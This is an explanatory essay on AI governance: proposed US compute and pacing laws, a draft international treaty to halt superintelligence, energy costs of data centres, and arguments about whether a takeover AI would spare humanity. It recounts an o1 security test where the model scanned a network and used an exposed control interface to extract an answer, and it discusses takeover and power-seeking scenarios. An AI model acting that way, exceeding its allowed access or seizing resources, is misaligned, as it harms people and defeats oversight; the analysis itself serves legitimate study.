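Three proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The act, a discussion draft, would let a federal body, CAISI, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and the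 FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would increase about 30-fold in that time. But the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately.

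Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. This is a problem for a limit on capabilities, because a regulator would need a measure that developers and courts accepted, and even METR's time horizons mainly cover work that a computer can check. A limit on inputs would be easier to specify, and compute is the most measurable input.

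*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of compute that companies can use for research on more capable AI. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company cuts its share for this research from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

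They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3, and a company whose total compute grows fourfold a year would return to its previous level of research compute in a little over a year. A cap on the share therefore causes a one-time delay, unless regulators keep lowering it.

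A second California bill, SB 27, would turn this idea into law. It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These developers would also have to wait a set period before using a new model to automate their own research. The bill leaves both the cap and the waiting period blank. In *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it might gain a year or so if all goes well. They worry that it exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which are becoming more capable as algorithms improve.

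One objection to limiting American companies is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that the limits would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. The American lead would therefore shrink more slowly than the objection implies, but Chinese developers also do their own research.

### The proposed international agreement

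The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused as well, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They therefore want almost every country to join. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that ran it day to day.

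The agreement starts with limits on training. Anyone could do a training run of less than 10²² FLOP without permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

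A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. Many can be downloaded, so the agreement could not stop people from using them, but it could try to prevent major improvements to them.

The next step is to register the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site if necessary, and submit a list of locations and serial numbers. The country would have to update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Private companies could keep the chips they own.

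Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. At half their peak speed in a low-precision format, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. So a small group with unregistered chips could reach the lower threshold fairly easily, but would have to run them for about two years to reach the upper one.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could limit total production, which would leave fewer chips for a sudden advance if the agreement collapsed.

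Inspectors would then check what the registered chips were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference, so chips with slow connections could still serve customers but could not train large models. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its operator would have to switch off the chips.

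Scher and colleagues hope that security features in the chips will eventually allow remote monitoring, but they expect good versions to take two to five years to develop. They also acknowledge that it would be hard for one country to be justifiably confident that another had no secret project. The agreement therefore relies on intelligence agencies and protected whistleblowers as well as inspectors. Countries would have to admit a surprise inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But both the United States and China would have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory.

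The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or helps people train models outside monitored sites. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial.

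If a country seemed to break the rules, another could demand an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. Penalties would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and similar pressure. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had never joined. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

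These rules might make sabotage more predictable than under the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because states would know in advance what could provoke an attack. Attacking a nuclear power would still be dangerous. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and suggest starting with measures to build trust.

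### How better algorithms weaken a cap

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the effective compute that a fixed cap allows also triples:

effective compute allowed = cap × 3^years

After three years, this is 27 times the original amount (3 × 3 × 3). The table applies the same rate to the proposed ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Years after the cap begins | Effective compute of a run at the cap, by the original standard | FLOP needed to match an original run of 10²⁴ | Time this takes on 16 H100s |
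|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |

Thresholds that only trigger reporting erode in the same way. Three years from now, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, could match one that would take 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's algorithms. That is about five times the compute of the largest run on Epoch AI's list, yet the model below the threshold would create no duties for its developer under SB 53.

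Regulators could lower the cap each year to compensate. Under the proposed agreement, the head of the technical body could change the cap immediately, but the change would last only 30 days unless the Executive Council approved making it permanent. However, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100s to less than one after three years. Inspectors would then eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

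They propose restricting research for this reason. The restriction could help even if it worked imperfectly. If it halved the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, effective compute under a fixed cap would grow about fivefold over three years instead of 27-fold. Efficiency may also improve more slowly at small scales than the average of threefold per year. At the 1.5-fold yearly rate that Hans Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, the increase over three years would be only 3.4-fold.

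But averages can hide sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size could undermine the agreement with little warning. A few researchers with common hardware might also discover an entirely different approach to AI.

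This is the weakest part of the proposal. Governments would regulate chips because ideas are hard to control, but the limit on chips would last only if governments controlled ideas too. A research ban could still slow progress considerably, since most researchers want to publish, earn a salary and obey the law. It would be much less reliable against a government that wanted to cheat.

### Capability gained after training

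A cap on training compute also does not limit what a model gains from extra compute at inference. Developers can let a model work on a problem for longer, or run many copies and choose the best answer. A model trained within the cap might then do things that once required a much larger one.

Scher and colleagues reply that their agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon. As of August 2025, they did not think it was obvious that using existing models, without training new ones, could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That view is harder to defend now that METR has tentatively attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. An agreement signed now would have to restrict the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which Scher and colleagues concede would require more invasive monitoring.

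The register of chips would still help. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain-equivalent, 16 H100s could run only about 16 brain-equivalents, while an automated laboratory with a million AI researchers would need a very large data centre. Inspectors would know where such data centres were and could order operators to slow their chips or switch them off. It would be much harder to let customers keep using a model while ensuring that none of its work contributed to forbidden research.

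### Whether compute measures risk

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. For example, Meta's small Llama 3 8B model outperformed Falcon 180B, which had more than 20 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and took roughly five times as much compute to train. Better data, further training and longer reasoning can all raise performance without much extra training compute.

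Hooker also notes that no model in use at the time had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold at that level did not address the harms of existing models and reflected a belief that larger ones would bring new dangers. Hooker recommends thresholds that change with the amount of compute developers use, combined with other measures of risk.

Scher and colleagues agree that it would be better to limit capabilities directly. They use compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing it afterwards may be too late if the model is dangerous. Sastry and colleagues also accept that some specialised models could be dangerous despite using little compute, and say governments need other policies for those.

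Hooker's criticism matters more when exceeding a threshold has more serious consequences. If a harmless model exceeds the EU threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary tests and paperwork, whereas the proposed treaty would prevent the model from being built. A threshold that always covered the largest 5% of models would keep reporting rules focused on the leading developers, but it would not work as a ban because it would rise as models became more dangerous.

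### The power that enforcement creates

Anyone who can cut off a developer's compute has power over that developer, and that power becomes more valuable as AI becomes more important. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies could try to turn regulators against their competitors, and that governments could use compute controls to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule. Monitoring could also expose private data and trade secrets. If chips had a remote off switch, hackers or a misaligned AI might take control of it.

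The proposed treaty would concentrate a great deal of power in two governments. They would decide which AI research was legal, have access to the training data of medium-sized models, and control who could buy advanced chips. Other countries could take part in discussions but would have no veto unless the Executive Council admitted them.

Scher and colleagues accept that some of these measures could help an authoritarian government, but they think the current course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Their proposed agreement would prevent that and give societies time to decide who should control such a system. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is likely within a few years, but if it is decades away or impossible, the agreement would create new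 surveillance powers to prevent something that was not imminent.

Sastry and colleagues recommend three safeguards that would limit the damage in either case: exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, using monitoring methods that protect privacy, and regularly reviewing which chips need controls. The first becomes harder to maintain as algorithms improve. A rule that covers a few thousand data centres today might later have to cover millions of personal computers. Governments that wanted to keep inspectors out of people's homes would then have to restrict research and publication instead.

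## Competition for energy between AI and people

A data centre's electricity use gives inspectors evidence of what its owner might be training, but it also burdens people who live nearby, because they share the site's grid, water and air. For now, the companies that run data centres pay for their power and are subject to the courts. A superintelligence beyond human control would not have to pay or obey the courts, and it could compete with people for far more than electricity.

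### Who bears the cost today

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3%. These totals include many data centres that have little to do with AI.

Data centres cluster, so they can use a large share of local electricity even though their global share is small. In 2023 they used 4.4% of American electricity and more than a fifth of Ireland's.

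Other customers can pay for some of this growth. Grid operators pay power stations to be ready for peak demand, and everyone on the grid shares the cost. PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to this cost for 2025–26. That is about $140 per resident, although businesses pay part of it. A data centre can also lower other customers' bills if the grid has spare capacity, because it helps pay for that capacity.

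Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, mostly for cooling, and that generating their electricity consumed about twelve times as much. That is modest for a whole country but can seriously burden a dry town. Data centres' electricity use causes only about 0.5% of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, but exhaust from a generator affects the people who live nearby. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines without air permits, on the grounds that the turbines were temporary, near neighbourhoods where most residents are Black.

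On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against data centres in nearly every one (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

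The ethical complaint about data centres is partly about fairness, since the benefits go to users and shareholders around the world while people living nearby get the pollution. It is also about consent, because a town can vote on whether a data centre is built but not on regional electricity prices or what the company trains there. Häggström thinks developers need the consent of most of humanity before they build superintelligence, which is the same complaint on a much larger scale.

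Critics also ask how else the power could be used. A one-gigawatt site uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. But closing the site would not necessarily send that power to homes, because the power station might not have been built without such a large customer.

AI might also offset the emissions from its energy use. The International Energy Agency estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, several times what it expects data centres to emit. It cautioned that nothing currently guarantees such wide use, and that cheaper energy services could lead people to use more of them. Even if AI did cut more emissions than it caused, that would not help people living next to the turbines that power data centres, so it is a better argument for compensating those neighbours than for overruling their objections.

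### Why almost any goal could call for more energy

The worry about a superintelligence is that it might take energy without asking or paying. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking relies on the same idea. For it to threaten people's energy supply, four things have to be true:

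1. The AI has goals and plans how to achieve them.
2. More energy and matter would help it achieve them.
3. Taking them costs the AI less than they are worth to it, even if people resist.
4. The AI gives little or no weight to the people who need them.

The second condition might hold even for modest goals. An AI whose only goal is an accurate library catalogue should need very little power, but it could use more to check the catalogue again, store more backups or guard the building. Although each addition would be worth less than the one before, the AI might never have a reason to stop if energy were almost free.

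That reasoning assumes the AI always prefers a better result, however small the gain. Designers might instead build one that stops when the result is good enough. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky doubts that this would last, because a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a successor that was not lazy. Companies also earn more from AI that persists with hard problems, so they will keep training for persistence.

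His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program on another machine, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. So o1 scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but weak evidence that a model would seek unlimited energy, because o1 only did what it needed to finish its task.

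Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the general argument that artificial agents will pursue power, but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its ultimate goals. A large army, for example, is of little use to an agent that wants to be trusted. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and a superintelligence fits that description better than today's systems do.

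Thorstad (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026) argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a strong enough version of the claim. Energy can be useful for most goals without an agent pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the conclusion as certain. The third and fourth conditions need separate evidence because neither follows from energy being useful.

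A shortage of energy makes the third condition more likely to hold. An AI with less energy can do less, but it gains proportionally more by taking the energy people use. An AI running on one gigawatt would increase its supply 20,000-fold by seizing the 20 terawatts that humanity uses, whereas an AI that already collected the Sun's entire output would gain about one part in 20 trillion. The incentive is therefore greatest while the AI is still confined to Earth and short of energy, provided it is strong enough to win.

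### Whether a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight

If an AI needs less of humanity's energy as it expands into space, people might hope that it would eventually leave them alone. Those who hope for this usually argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky wrote his sunlight argument in reply to this claim.

Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap in front of it. The cost of the gap is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

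Earth's share = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² ÷ [4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The sunlight that reaches Earth is less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, but it carries nearly 9,000 times as much energy as humanity uses. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave us this sunlight with asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to hand over the money.

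People might offer to buy sunlight from a superintelligent AI. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the time needed to obtain 30 hot dogs and 30 buns from 26 hours to 25 for the more productive country, and from 50 hours to 45 for the less productive one. But the calculation only compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the less productive country's land. Yudkowsky also points out that horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay.

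Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, makes a similar argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* about the energy stored in living things. From memory, he estimates that a square metre of biosphere holds about as much energy as the same ground receives in ten days of sunlight. Although this is a small amount, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take energy from both the biosphere and the Sun, as long as each yielded more energy than collecting it used.

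The critics' best reply is that the AI may not be completely indifferent to people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, answering Soares, estimates that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its eventual resources by killing humanity. Societies routinely spend larger shares of their income on things they care about only slightly. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals they will never see. If an AI cared about people even that much, it would have a reason to spare them, because it would give up so little by doing so.

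In the *Transcript* of a follow-up discussion for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI "would only need to care for us by a very tiny fraction" to spare humanity, but he disputes that it would care even that much. He argues that if developers knew how to make an AI care, the size of the solar system would not matter, because the food energy that keeps 8 billion people alive is only about 800 gigawatts. Soares thinks that giving a superintelligence even a slight, lasting concern for people is almost as hard as aligning it fully. A weak preference for "something like humans" might also lead it to build an improved imitation and discard the actual humans.

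Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, puts rough numbers on the dispute in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The estimates assume that misaligned AI has already taken power. The notes give an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they care about people or because some other powerful being, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. They also give about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and suffices.

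The same notes put the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25%, and the expected death toll at about half of all people. Many of those deaths would come during the takeover, when killing people might help the AI win. One reader gave only a 10% to 15% chance that an AI would care about people even a little. Redwood Research calls the notes low-effort and speculative, so the percentages are mainly useful for showing where people disagree.

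Part of the disagreement is about what "caring slightly" means. One AI might set aside a billionth of whatever it owns for humanity, as a rich person might give a fixed share to charity. Another might value humanity as much as a million stars. A billionth of the galaxies within an AI's reach could be one galaxy with a hundred billion stars, in which case the first AI would give up far more to save Earth than the second would. Nobody knows which kind of preference training would produce.

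Yudkowsky is therefore right that the size of the solar system alone would not protect people. His stronger conclusion, that such an AI would not spare Earth, assumes it would care too little about people to give up even a billionth of the sunlight. The sunlight calculation gives no evidence about how much it would care. An AI that spared people might still not spare the planet. Redwood Research notes that an AI with a very slight motive to spare people might put them in shelters and destroy everything outside.

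### How fast an automated economy could grow

Collecting sunlight on such a scale would take an enormous number of machines. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note, that AI could build these machines surprisingly quickly because robots could run factories that make more robots. They expect this to start after AI has automated intellectual work and to go more slowly at first.

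In the first stage, AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. Better instructions might double each worker's output, better management might triple a firm's output, and office workers moving to manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Together these changes would multiply physical output by about ten. In the second stage, robots replace the workers. American manufacturing produces goods each year worth about half as much as its buildings and machines, so it would need about two years to reproduce them. Davidson and Hadshar think better management would shorten this to about a year.

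Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In most industries, production has to double one to ten times before costs halve. If robot costs halved after every three doublings, as in the economy as a whole, the first three doublings would take a year each and the next three would take six months each. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the fastest doublings might eventually take days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

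*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates a similar starting speed using better data. The American government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaced the human workers in these figures with robots and computer chips, assumed no new technology, and calculated how fast the system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Output would double roughly every year, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels.

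A real transition would start more slowly, because hardly any of the robots exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then another two to double again. If people had to keep doing one task in 20, output could still grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers stopped it.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a series of calculations by Binder, reports that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and a forum user who reposted the interview objected that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely one is. That objection seems right, because the yearly doubling is a maximum for an economy that makes almost nothing except more industry. If that economy reinvested half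 its output and spent the rest on people, it would double every 20 months.

Energy sets another limit on the speed. A solar panel cannot help to build a second panel until it has produced enough energy to do so, which takes its energy payback time:

energy payback time = energy needed to build the system ÷ energy it delivers per day

If an energy system takes 100 megajoules to build and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Even if all its output went into building more systems, the number of systems would take at least about 0.7 times the payback time, or seven days, to double. Today's large solar installations take about a year to produce as much energy as was used to build them, so a solar-powered economy that used them would take at least about eight months to double.

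Much of that energy goes into making panels that can survive outdoors for 25 years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Binder's design for a minimal solar power system in an economy with plentiful robot labour. Its panels are thin plastic films that last one year. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines included, the system generates as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. The shortest doubling time is about 16 days once construction delays and the energy to build the factories are included. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and the supply of robots or chips could limit growth long before energy did.

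Epoch AI thinks forecasters have studied how capable AI might become but have too rarely calculated how hard it would be to build particular machines, such as a Dyson sphere. It suggests choosing a technology, stating what the AI can do, and then working out the time and resources required. It also considers comparisons with fruit flies weak evidence, because a fly's growth rate may have little bearing on a factory's. By that standard, Binder's doubling time of a year is better supported than Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time of days or weeks, though it still assumes that robots can do all the work.

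### Waste heat

An economy that keeps doubling soon meets a physical ceiling, because almost all the energy it uses ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount, at an effective temperature of about 255 kelvin. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a small increase in heat causes about a quarter of that percentage increase in temperature. If industry adds new heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight:

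warming ≈ 255 × 0.01 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.6 °C

This takes about 1,200 terawatts, or 60 times humanity's present energy use. The calculation leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. With feedbacks included, the same added heat from greenhouse gases would eventually cause nearly 2 °C of warming.

The table assumes that energy use grows in line with output, and counts from when the automated economy uses as much energy as the world does today.

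| New heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Warming before feedbacks | Time if output doubles every year | Time if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 0.6 °C | 6 years | 12 years |
| 10% | 600 | 6 °C | 9 years | 18 years |
| 100% | 6,000 | 48 °C | 13 years | 25 years |

At one doubling every 16 days, reaching the level in the first row would take about three months. If world energy use instead grew by 2% a year, it would take about two centuries, which is why people seldom worry about waste heat now.

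The limit applies to energy that would not otherwise have reached the Earth's surface as heat. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, gives nuclear fusion and solar power beamed from space as examples. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they take up land. If panels deliver 40 watts per square metre on average, 1,200 terawatts would take about 30 million square kilometres, which is roughly the area of Africa and nearly twice that of the world's cropland. An AI economy that used panels instead of fusion would therefore pose less of a threat to the climate but could threaten the food supply.

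Machines can tolerate much more heat than people can. A 6 °C rise would be disastrous for agriculture, but computer chips already run far hotter than any climate. The same rise would increase Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, by only about 2%. An AI that gave no weight to human life would have little reason to limit warming to a level people could survive.

### What would be left for people

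People could lose access to energy even if AI did exactly what its owners asked. Pueyo, an ecologist, imagines a superintelligent economy in which firms face almost no political limits and the fastest-growing ones drive out the rest. Firms grow by keeping as much of their output as they can:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − wear on machines − taxes

People buy food and electricity with money that comes from wages, payments to owners and taxes. If machines can do all the work, a firm that pays people nothing grows faster than one that supports them. Pueyo argues that even the owners would eventually lose this income, because firms that paid them no dividends would outcompete firms that did.

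Optimists reply that even a tiny share of an enormous economy would make everyone rich. Pueyo answers that this fails if food stays scarce. If a person's income doubled while food became ten times as expensive, they could buy only a fifth as much food. Pueyo compares this to the role biofuels played in recent famines, when drivers and hungry people competed for the same crops.

Governments could prevent the outcome Pueyo describes by taxing the firms or reserving land and energy for people, so it would be a political failure that voters could try to stop. But Binder warns that voters might lose their influence. Governments have long needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and an automated economy would supply both money and weapons without them. Governments could then ignore their people, as rulers who live on oil revenue already can.

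An uncaring AI in control of the economy would have no taxpayers or voters to consider. If it shaded the fields or overheated the planet, crops would fail and most people would starve, whether or not the AI intended this or even noticed. Even a limited expansion could cause this, because people need land, water and a narrow range of temperatures as well as the 800 gigawatts in their food.

Even if the AI did care slightly about people, competition with rivals could keep it from sparing them. Redwood Research expects that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month. A patient AI with no competitors would lose almost nothing from that delay, since it could use the universe for billions of years. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few days' advantage could decide who gets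 most of the resources. If industry doubles every year, an AI that pauses for a month ends up with about 6% less industry than a rival that does not. If industry doubles every 16 days, the AI ends up with about a quarter of its rival's industry and probably can't protect anyone.
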